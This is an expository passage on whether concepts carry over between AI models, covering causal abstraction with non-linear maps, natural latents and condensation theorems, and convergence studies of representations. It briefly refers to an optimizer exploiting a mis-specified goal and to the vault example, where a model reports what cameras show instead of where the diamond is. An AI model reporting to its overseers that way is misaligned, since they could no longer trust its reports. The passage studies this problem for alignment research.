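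Labels are the most direct kind of supervision. In the apple example, ripeness is some weighted sum of w₁ and w₂, so knowing the true ripeness of two apples is normally enough to find the weights. With 100 latent variables and a linear link, 100 labelled apples are normally enough. But if the link can be any non-linear function, infinitely many functions fit any finite list of labels and disagree about other apples. Labels are also limited to cases that people understand, as in the vault example.

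Changes in the world can provide implicit supervision. Suppose a cold summer lowers average ripeness by 1 and does not change average size. In the turned model, the same summer lowers w₁ by 0.71 and raises w₂ by 0.71. A learner who assumes that most events change one factor at a time has a reason to prefer the ripeness model, but that assumption does not come from the photographs.

The 2018 paper stresses that the bias has to suit both the model and the data. A preference for one set of latent variables makes the answer unique, but the answer is right only if the world has the structure that the preference assumes. The paper leaves open the possibility of separating factors in practice, since real data may have structure that a learner can use.

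### Reading an algorithm into a network

Researchers can do more with a network than Quine's translator could do with a speaker, because they can change the network's activations and see what happens. Causal abstraction uses such changes to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm.

1. The researchers write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables.
2. They choose an alignment map, an invertible function that recodes a layer's activations so that certain coordinates stand for one of those variables.
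3. They run the network on two inputs and copy the variable's coordinates from one run into the other.
4. They undo the recoding, let the network finish, and check whether its output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. In one task, the network receives four items and must report whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". For the items a, a, b, c, the first comparison is true and the second is false, so the answer is no. If the researchers replace the first comparison's value with a "false" copied from another run, both comparisons are false and the answer should change to yes.

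Most researchers use linear alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
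- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from actual inputs. Roughly, it holds because the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can itself compute what the algorithm would. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

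The experiments show that training can find such maps. On the equality task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer of a trained network, while non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. Even on networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a prompt in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, a model should answer "Juana". Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. Yet non-linear maps scored 100% when aligning the algorithm with untrained models of every size, and could also align it with the small trained models that failed the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with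 it almost perfectly throughout training.

Someone with a correct definition of "goal" could therefore use a powerful enough map to find almost any goal in a network that has learned nothing. Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, but a linear map may miss variables the network represents non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance the two risks and recommend deciding case by case.

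The result has limits. For one of the three algorithms, no map got much above 50% on the equality task, probably because the maps were not complex enough. The Juana map also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new kinds of cases can therefore expose some false links.

### Which disagreements matter

An optimizer can't exploit some kinds of indeterminacy about what a word refers to. According to *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014), Quine held that saying Smith's word "rabbit" refers to rabbits means only that pairing it with our word is part of a translation that fits all of Smith's observable behaviour. If two complete translations fit everything an agent could ever do, choosing between them doesn't change what it does. A robot ordered to "make number 12 red" will paint the same house whether we interpret the order as being about houses or addresses.

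Likewise, the agent would have grown the ripest apples it could if the programmers had rewritten their goal for the turned model as (w₁ − w₂)/√2, which equals z₁. The loss came from reusing the phrase "first latent variable" in the turned model without rewriting it.

Partial translations are more dangerous. Suppose an agent should produce as many gavagai as possible, and can raise either ten rabbits that live for one year or three that live for eight. It will choose the ten if it counts rabbits, but the three if it counts one-year stages of rabbits, because the three have 24 stages in total and the ten have only 10. Pointing could not distinguish these readings. The numbered objection depends only on cases like this, in which links that fit the available evidence lead to different actions, not on Quine's conclusion that there is no right answer.

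### What can narrow the choice

The American philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam by arguing that reference depends on more than use, because some properties are more natural than others and so more eligible to be what a word refers to. On this view, "cat" refers to cats because the cherry interpretation needs a contrived relation that takes far longer to define in terms of the world's basic properties. The same constraint rules out Newman's lists. Lewis adds that the constraint applies whether or not anyone states it, so Putnam can't treat it as one more sentence to reinterpret.

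Naturalness helps less when the rival referents are about equally natural, as rabbits and stages of rabbits may be. Some concepts people care about may also be quite unnatural, and Byrnes suspects that manipulation is one of them. Lewis used naturalness to explain what makes an interpretation correct, but a training process need not favour the properties he counted as natural.

Limiting the complexity of a map is a practical version of his idea. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the linear map's score on the largest Pythia model rose roughly in step with the model's performance, as one would hope from a sound test. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they may have supplied part of the answer. Preferring simplicity also doesn't help us choose between the two apple models, which are equally simple unless something outside the photographs favours ripeness.

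In *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Bostrom argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and probably not very high. How quickly children learn words is some evidence for this. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) set out to solve the problem of Quine's indeterminacy, and point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. If a word had a million equally likely meanings and each example ruled out half of them, a child would need about 20 examples. Five examples would be enough to choose among only about 32 meanings. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that children must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word.

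This is good evidence that people share a strong bias towards certain concepts, but it doesn't show where the bias comes from. If it comes mostly from the human brain, an AI system could lack it and still predict the world equally well. If it comes mostly from the world, other learners should acquire it too. Wentworth and Lorell favour the second explanation and look for conditions under which a latent variable in one model must also be present, in some form, in other models that make the same predictions.

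## When is a concept guaranteed to carry over to another model?

Wentworth and Lorell's conditions grew out of work on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that different minds will share many concepts. In his early work on the hypothesis, Wentworth looked for the information about a thing that still matters far away from it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of an overview of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work in this area. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique of the programme's progress, its relevance to alignment and its methods. The theorems most relevant to the numbered objection came two years later.

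### Two agents with the same predictions

In Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper, Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models give the same probabilities to some observables, which the agents divide into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each agent uses a latent variable to explain how the parts are related, and the two latents may look completely different. Alice wants to know when Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine hers, whichever latent he uses.

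A latent M is a mediator if X₁ and X₂ are independent for anyone who knows M:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) · P(X₂ | M).

A variable M is a mediator between two parts of a system if, once M is known, neither part gives any further information about the other. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed molecular states of two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring one region helps predict the other only because it reveals the temperature, so temperature is a mediator.

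A latent R is redundant if X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone, meaning that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, if you cut a photograph of a bicycle into small patches, any one of them may show the bicycle's colour. The temperature of the gas is also redundant, since either region gives almost the same estimate.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Temperature qualifies, at least approximately. The bicycle's colour probably doesn't, because the patches also share the lighting, so knowing the colour does not make them independent.

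### A mediator determines whatever is redundant

The first theorem is that if M is a mediator and R is redundant, M determines R. Suppose instead that, for some value of M, the bicycle were equally likely to be red or blue. The patches are independent given M, so each would show red half the time regardless of the other, and they would disagree half the time. But redundancy means they never disagree, so M must determine the colour.

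*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* reproves the theorem in the language of information theory, which allows a very short argument. Let H(R | M) be the uncertainty about R, in bits, that remains for someone who knows M. Both X₁ and X₂ contain the whole of R, so they must share at least that much information:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) = 0.

The approximate version adds up the errors. If X₁ and X₂ still share ε_med bits given M, and each part leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R, then

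H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they differ only in how their values are labelled, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

So if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator, his determines hers. This holds for every model Bob could have that agrees with Alice's about X₁ and X₂ and explains how they are related, whereas De Blanc's maps had no such guarantee.

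### Why only natural latents have this guarantee

The second theorem is that only a natural latent has this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once X₁ is known it cannot vary and so is independent of X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, and since the theorem assumes that Alice's latent is a mediator, it must be natural.

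That assumption is necessary. A "latent" that always equals 7 is determined by anything Bob might use, but it explains nothing.

A concept can carry over in the theorem's sense even if the other model has no variable for it. If Bob uses X₁, he has a complete record of the molecules in one region of the gas but no variable for temperature. Temperature still counts as carried over because it could be computed from his record. The theorem therefore doesn't prove the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about the concepts that minds actually use.

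Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect a system to learn natural latents. A system that predicts one part of the world from another, and can pass only limited information from the first to the second, should tend to pass on the smallest summary sufficient for the prediction, which is the natural latent. A system that must keep working when individual inputs fail should tend to track the information its inputs share. Both arguments seem plausible, but neither is a proof.

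The guarantee also leaves part of the apple problem unsolved. One model described apples by ripeness and size, and the other by two mixtures of them, w₁ and w₂. Suppose the observables are two photographs of the same apple that both show its ripeness and size clearly. The natural latent is then the pair (ripeness, size), and that pair carries over. But ripeness and size determine w₁ and w₂, and vice versa, so the two pairs are the same natural latent with different labels, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer ripeness to w₁.

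To single out ripeness, Alice needs observables that share ripeness and nothing else. Photographs of two apples from the same crate might work, if the apples ripened together but grew to unrelated sizes. Ripeness is natural over those photographs, but w₁ is not, because it depends partly on the size of one apple. Any latent in Bob's model that explains why the two apples resemble each other then determines ripeness.

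### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work out the errors in an example with a coin. Carol doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times (X₁) and notes the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times (X₂).

The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent given the bias. Let R be the median of the first batch. X₁ determines R exactly, but X₂ determines it only approximately, because a nearly fair coin may give mostly heads in one batch and mostly tails in the other. Each possible number of heads in the second batch gives a probability that the first batch was mostly heads, and the entropy of that probability measures the remaining uncertainty about R. The average over all 1,001 possible numbers is 0.058 bits.

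A rough estimate gives the same answer. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the median is in doubt only for coins within 0.03 of fair. These are about 6% of all coins, and each contributes up to one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that, given the bias, the uncertainty about the median is at most about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, so the bound is fairly close in this case.

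The median is redundant but not a mediator, so it does not determine the bias. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, but the median shows only that there were more heads than tails. The bias, to a sensible precision, is a natural latent, since each batch gives nearly the same estimate of it.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low remaining uncertainty about a latent implies that some function gives the right answer with high probability. It does for a latent with a finite number of values, because the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the uncertainty in bits. Here the remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, so the limit is 2.9%. The medians of Carol's two batches disagree about 1.8% of the time.

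Both figures are averages over all the coins Carol might have. For an exactly fair coin, the medians disagree half the time. The theorem therefore guarantees accuracy only on average, which is weaker than a bound that applies in every state and so holds up against an optimizer.

### When natural latents exist

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent for anyone who knows that common value. For example, suppose two patches always show the same colour, red or blue, and each is sharp or blurred by its own independent coin flip. Their joint probabilities form blocks:

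| | X₂ red, sharp | X₂ red, blurred | X₂ blue, sharp | X₂ blue, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ red, sharp | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ red, blurred | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ blue, sharp | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X₁ blue, blurred | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The colour says which block the patches are in, and inside a block they are independent, so colour is a natural latent.

A small amount of noise can eliminate an exact natural latent. Suppose each patch has an independent 1% chance of showing the wrong colour. Every cell of the table is then positive, so only a constant can be determined with certainty from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A constant doesn't explain why the patches usually match, so no exact natural latent remains.

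Colour still satisfies the conditions approximately. Each patch leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about it, so any mediator Bob uses leaves at most 0.16 of the colour's one bit uncertain. If the chance of a wrong colour is 10%, each patch leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty and the bound rises to 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing.

Larger observables can fix this. If X₁ and X₂ are each a group of 11 such patches, the majority colour in a group is almost always right, and the bound drops below 0.01 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same approach for 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. They treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another, because the proven error bound grows with the number of observables.

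### Concepts that the observables do not settle

Some concepts explain the observables but can't be determined from them. The discussion under Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives an example. The temperature of a room affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goose pimples. If you know the temperature, looking at the mirror doesn't help you predict whether you have goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature by checking your skin, even though you still don't know what the temperature is.

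This is a stochastic natural latent. The translation theorems use the deterministic kind, which requires that each observable determine the latent. The stochastic kind requires only that, once you know either observable, the other adds no information about the latent. Since human concepts are often vague, it would help Alice if the existence of a stochastic natural latent guaranteed that a deterministic one exists too. In the mirror example, the deterministic latent would be roughly whether the room is at a temperature that fogs the mirror. That works only if you get goose pimples at about the same temperatures.

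In the exact case, the proof is easy, because a stochastic natural latent is the block label from the table plus random noise, and Alice can drop the noise. *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) asked for a proof of the approximate case. Wentworth and Lorell announced one in August 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in it that nobody could repair.

A year later, Lorell published a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026), after about a month of work with language models. For any stochastic latent S over two finite observables, there is a deterministic latent D such that

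I(X₁; X₂ | D) + H(D | X₁) + H(D | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | S) + I(S; X₁ | X₂) + I(S; X₂ | X₁)],

with C = 1771. The left side adds up the errors of D, and the bracket adds up those of S.

Lorell gives the proof only in Lean, a proof checker that has accepted it. As with IronFleet, a person still has to judge whether the formal statement is the right one. There is some independent evidence that it is. A commenter had already written the conjecture in Lean without using AI, and then proved that version using Lorell's files and a little extra code.

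The size of C matters. If the errors of S add up to 0.001 bits, the theorem guarantees only that D's error is at most about 1.8 bits, which is useless for a concept that contains one bit. A later comment reports a proof with C = 96, which lowers this bound to about 0.1 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the best constant is near 2, and another comment reports a proof that it is at least 1.948. The same commenter also reports an extension to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

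The theorem limits only the total error. A comment on the post gives a counterexample, written by the language model Claude Opus 5, to a stronger version that would limit each error separately. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. S reveals X₁ in 1% of cases and is blank otherwise, so it explains 1% of the connection between the bits and has a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that explains at least as much has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits. A constant explains none of the connection but has almost the same total error as S. A small gain in explanation can therefore disappear when Alice replaces a noisy concept with a deterministic one.

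### How much the assumptions rule out

The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and a small difference can matter. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two copies of a document of 1,000 random bits. Alice believes that they always match, and her latent is the text of the first copy. Bob believes that they are unrelated in 1% of cases. His latent records the text when they match, and otherwise records only that they don't. His latent is an exact mediator in his model, but on average it leaves 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 bits of Alice's latent undetermined. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, D(Alice ‖ Bob), is only about 0.015 bits.

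The translation is perfect in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, no single text exists for Alice's concept to refer to. An AI system that predicts better than people will differ from them in such ways, and will account for cases that they have wrongly ruled out. But the observables need not cover everything the agents model, so the guarantee can still apply to the parts of the world that both agents predict equally well.

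Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the observables, and the division determines which concepts are natural. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are photographs of one bicycle, and b₁ and b₂ are photographs of another. The two photographs of each bicycle share only its colour, and the colours of the two bicycles are unrelated.

| X₁ | X₂ | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ and b₁ | a₂ and b₂ | The colours of both bicycles |
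| a₁ | a₂, b₁ and b₂ | The colour of the first bicycle |
| a₁ and a₂ | b₁ and b₂ | Only a constant |

Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the two parts as separated in space or time. This is a reasonable default for physical objects, but it leaves many possible divisions.

Some things people care about, such as the names on Wentworth's spacecraft plaque, leave too little trace in the observables to pass the test. Even when there are plenty of traces, two different concepts can both pass. In the vault example, suppose that tampering fools all the cameras in one case out of 10,000. "Where the diamond is" and "where the cameras show the diamond" then determine each other to within about 0.0015 bits. If one of them is natural over two camera feeds, the other is too, up to a tiny error. The theorem therefore does not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

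Finally, a translation can exist and still be hard to find. The theorem limits how much uncertainty remains about Alice's latent, but not how complicated the function from Bob's latent to Alice's can be. Bob could store the temperature in a scrambled form that nobody can decode in practice. *Condensation and relevance* notes that neural networks often spread the meaning of a representation across a whole vector of numbers. Sutter and colleagues' results are also a reason not to rely on training a very flexible map to find the translation.

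Natural latents do make this search easier in one respect. Alice can calculate her latent separately from X₁ and from X₂, so she can label every observation and set aside those where the two results differ.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but people use many concepts that apply to overlapping parts of the world. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers this more general case. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to minimize the total length of the notebooks fetched, with no limit on how much is stored.

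Demski's example is a desk where a clerk answers questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics, which both use differential equations. Suppose fluid mechanics takes 100 pages to explain and population dynamics takes 80, and both explanations include the same 50 pages on differential equations. The table shows how many pages the clerk fetches.

| Notebooks | Fluid mechanics only | Population dynamics only | Both |
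|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| One for each subject | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| One for each subject, one for the shared equations | 100 | 80 | 130 |

The last arrangement, which gives differential equations their own notebook, is best for every set of questions. The first is good enough for ordinary compression, which only minimizes the total length.

In the probabilistic version, notebooks are latent variables, and the answers are "given" variables that the latents must reproduce. *Elementary condensation* gives the example of recording only that a text is about animals. This is not a valid representation of the text, because you can't tell from it whether a word was "cat" or "dog". The score for a set of given variables is the sum of the entropies of the latents that contribute to any variable in the set. Each latent's entropy is conditional on the latents that contribute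 to all the same given variables and at least one other. The score is always at least the joint entropy of the set, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) applies this to 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters in two groups, and the clusters all share one of three possible shapes. A model that predicts each point from the points before it scores badly on most sets, because a question about one late point involves the information in all the earlier ones. A model with variables for the shape, the group centres and the cluster centres scores far better on most sets. Its score isn't perfect because one point doesn't quite determine the centre of its cluster.

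In a perfect condensation, any single given variable determines every latent that contributes to it, which is the redundancy condition again. Eisenstat proved that if two perfect condensations have the same given variables, then any latent in one, grouped with all the broader latents above it, and the corresponding group in the other determine each other. In the library example, the guarantee covers fluid mechanics together with differential equations, but not the fluid mechanics notebook alone.

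Agreement between natural latents is a special case in which one notebook holds everything the observables share and each observable has its own private notebook. Condensation also doesn't need the division into two parts. With the four bicycle photographs, one notebook holds the first bicycle's colour and is tagged a₁ and a₂, and another does the same for the second bicycle. Somebody still has to choose the given variables, and Demski points out that splitting observations into variables already imposes a set of concepts on them.

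Demski also notes that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. The key, power reading and radio signal from the earlier example show why. Each is one random bit, any two are independent, and any two determine the third. Because no two share information, each needs its own one-bit notebook. Someone who asks about all three must then fetch three bits, although the three together contain only two bits of information. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that its assumptions about tags and simultaneous questions are hard to justify except by the results they lead to.

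Real data will rarely condense perfectly, so the theory needs looser conditions that still guarantee agreement. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes "almost perfect" condensation, in which it takes several given variables to determine a latent instead of just one. If the latents within each model also contribute to clearly different sets of variables, the two models' latents should match one to one. If this holds for only one model, each of its latents should match a group of latents in the other. If it holds for neither, a small set of latents in one model should still determine each latent in the other. Eisenstat says that such theorems can be proved but does not state them formally, and he calls his worked example artificial. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* tries to connect these conditions to the original scores.

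A random walk illustrates the weakest of these guarantees. At each step, a walker moves up or down at random, and two people summarize the path by recording the walker's position at certain times. Each person picks a time near the middle, then a time near the middle of each half, and so on, but their times differ. The two summaries explain the path equally well. No record appears in both, although a few records from one person are enough to infer any record from the other with reasonable confidence. A link from "the position halfway" in one person's model would therefore have to point to a combination of variables in the other's.

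Eisenstat suspects that many natural cases, such as the colours at different points of a visual scene, fail even a more flexible version of the conditions. In his example, a tree and one of its branches count as separate latents only if an observer can work out the tree's rough shape without looking at the branch. That is possible for a twig, but not for a branch so large that the tree's rough shape depends on it.

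## Do separately trained models arrive at the same concepts?

The theorems on natural latents and condensation give conditions under which a concept must carry over to another model. Whether real networks come close to meeting them is a question for experiments, and the answer depends on what counts as having the same concept. Researchers use the phrase for at least three things:

- Two models can have similar geometry, meaning that they treat the same items as close together or far apart.
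- They can share a feature, so that one variable inside one model corresponds to one variable inside the other.
- They can share a boundary, meaning that they agree on what falls under the concept even in unusual cases, such as a wax apple.

Linking a formal definition to a learned model requires a feature in the model that corresponds to the defined concept, and an optimizer will search for cases where that feature's boundary is wrong. Most of the evidence on whether separately trained models arrive at the same concepts is about the geometry of their representations.

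### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow and train on more data and tasks, their embeddings converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as networks see only the photographs and texts they train on.

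Embeddings from two models may have different lengths, and their numbers have no common order, so researchers compare which items are close together within each model. For each item, Huh and colleagues found the ten closest items in each model and counted how many were on both lists. If four of the ten match, the item scores 0.4. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all items, so it runs from 0 to 1.

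They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks resembled one another more, while weak models varied. They then compared language models from three families with vision models trained in several ways, giving the vision models 1,024 Wikipedia images and the language models the captions. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest similarity score.

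Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning that about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) on average, so the agreement is above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, bigger models are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealized world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one underlying event, and the reverse. Some networks learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. In the idealized world, such a network measures the similarity of a and b, up to a constant, as

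log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))].

Suppose bicycles appear 1% of the time, helmets 2%, and both 0.2%. They occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, so the similarity is log 10, or about 2.3. This value is the same whether the network learns from pictures of bicycles and helmets or from the words.

Real observations of different kinds do not correspond one to one. As Huh and colleagues point out, touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, and it is hard to see how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect the information shared by two kinds of data to limit how far models trained on them can agree. They also note that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

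### Correcting the scores for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that bigger models can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. One cause is the length of their embeddings. A common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items and ranges from 0 to 1. For n items and two unrelated sets of random embeddings of length d, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is about 0.5 for embeddings of length 1,024 and 0.8 for length 4,096. Real embeddings vary mostly along a few directions, so their scores are usually inflated less than those of random embeddings.

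The other cause is the search over layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the best score tends to be higher for the deeper models by chance alone.

Their correction shuffles the captions so they no longer match their images, then repeats the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find the score τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. An observed score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, if τ is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

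Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after the correction. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

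In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once. CKA covers all the items and uses numerical similarities, whereas the nearest-neighbour score covers small neighbourhoods and uses only lists of items. They built a measure that covers all the items but doesn't compare the distances themselves. For each model, it connects the 1,024 items into a single network with the shortest possible total length, which takes 1,023 links, and then counts the links that two models share. All 204 pairs scored above chance, and the scores generally rose with model size, as the nearest-neighbour scores did.

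They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. The weight is exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)|/t), where d₁ and d₂ are the two distances, rescaled to be comparable, and a smaller t penalises differences more. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost zero at t = 0.01. With this weighting, the nearest-neighbour score kept 86% of its value at t = 1, 39% at t = 0.1 and 6% at t = 0.01, and its rise with model size gradually disappeared as t decreased.

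You and colleagues describe this as much weaker convergence in distances. The figures are roughly what one would expect if the models' distances differed by a moderate 15% to 20% on average. The study's strictest tests require distances to match within 1% or better.

### Millions of neighbours instead of a thousand

All these scores come from about a thousand items. If a collection contains only a few cars, two models can agree on a car's nearest neighbours because there are few other cars to choose from. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million items. The score for ten neighbours between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

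With more cars to choose from, the vision model might pick one photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't match. When Koepke and colleagues defined the neighbourhood as the nearest 1% of items, so that it grew with the collection, the score stayed about the same. Image and text models therefore agree on broad categories and much less on fine distinctions.

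This affects how to read the chance-corrected results. Gröger and colleagues describe neighbourhoods of ten items out of 1,024 as local, but ten items are about 1% of the collection, which Koepke and colleagues call coarse. You and colleagues built their network of links from the same 1,024 items, so their results have the same limitation.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the disagreement. When Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for a set of labelled photographs, agreement between vision and text models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They ranked all pairs of items by distance in each model and compared the rankings. Agreement between vision and text models was 51% to 58% of the agreement among vision models. Within single categories, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77% to 85%, so the two kinds of model share some fine detail.

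They also tested whether 55 language models, including recent ones, followed the original trend. Recent models that scored higher on benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge did not agree more with DINOv2. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to next-word prediction and common sense. Each comparison kept the vision model fixed, and the result might differ if both the language and vision models improved.

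The models most relevant to the diamond maximizer are those that predict how an environment will change. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that such models converge when they learn the same environment, but only within limits that depend on their architecture.

### Translating without a dictionary

If two models have the same geometry, we should be able to translate between them without being told which items correspond. Suppose one model places three unnamed items at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places the same items at 10, 12 and 13. In both, the gaps are 1 and 2, so the item at 0 must correspond to the one at 13, 1 to 12, and 3 to 10. If the positions were 0, 1 and 2 in one model and 10, 11 and 12 in the other, we couldn't tell from the distances which end items correspond.

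Practical methods often use cycle consistency. They train one translator from model A to model B and another from B to A, and penalize any item that does not return to where it started. This is not enough, because a pair of translators that swaps "cat" and "dog" in both directions also returns every item to its starting point. The translated items must also have the same overall distribution as B's own items, but every rotation of the apple models would pass both tests.

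Successful translation is therefore good evidence that the models' geometry is similar, and asymmetric enough to determine which points correspond. Jha and colleagues (2025) translated between text embeddings without paired examples, and Schnaus and colleagues (2025) matched images with text, also without pairs. Koepke and colleagues argue that such results come from restricted settings, such as the datasets with 100 categories that Schnaus and colleagues used, and do not scale to real collections of images and text. Two text models agree much more closely than a text model and a vision model do, so translation between them should be easier.

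Huh and colleagues describe a related result by Moschella and colleagues, who joined an encoder trained on English to a decoder trained on French without training a layer to connect them. To do this, they described each item by its similarities to a set of reference items that both models can represent.

### The same network with different features

Two models with similar geometry may not share individual features. To look for features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Each feature has its own direction in the activations. Many researchers hope that these features are the concepts the original network uses.

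In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random initialization. They matched features between the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions, which detect features, and once using the decoder directions, which write them back. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

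Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in no other. Overlap decreased when the autoencoders learned longer lists of features and increased with longer training. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent, and earlier studies of that type, with shorter lists, had found more than 90% overlap.

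An unshared feature can look meaningful enough that a researcher might reasonably take it for one of the network's own concepts. One autoencoder had a feature for definite articles and other words common in legal language, and this description predicted well where the feature was active. The feature matched to it in the other autoencoder responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.27.

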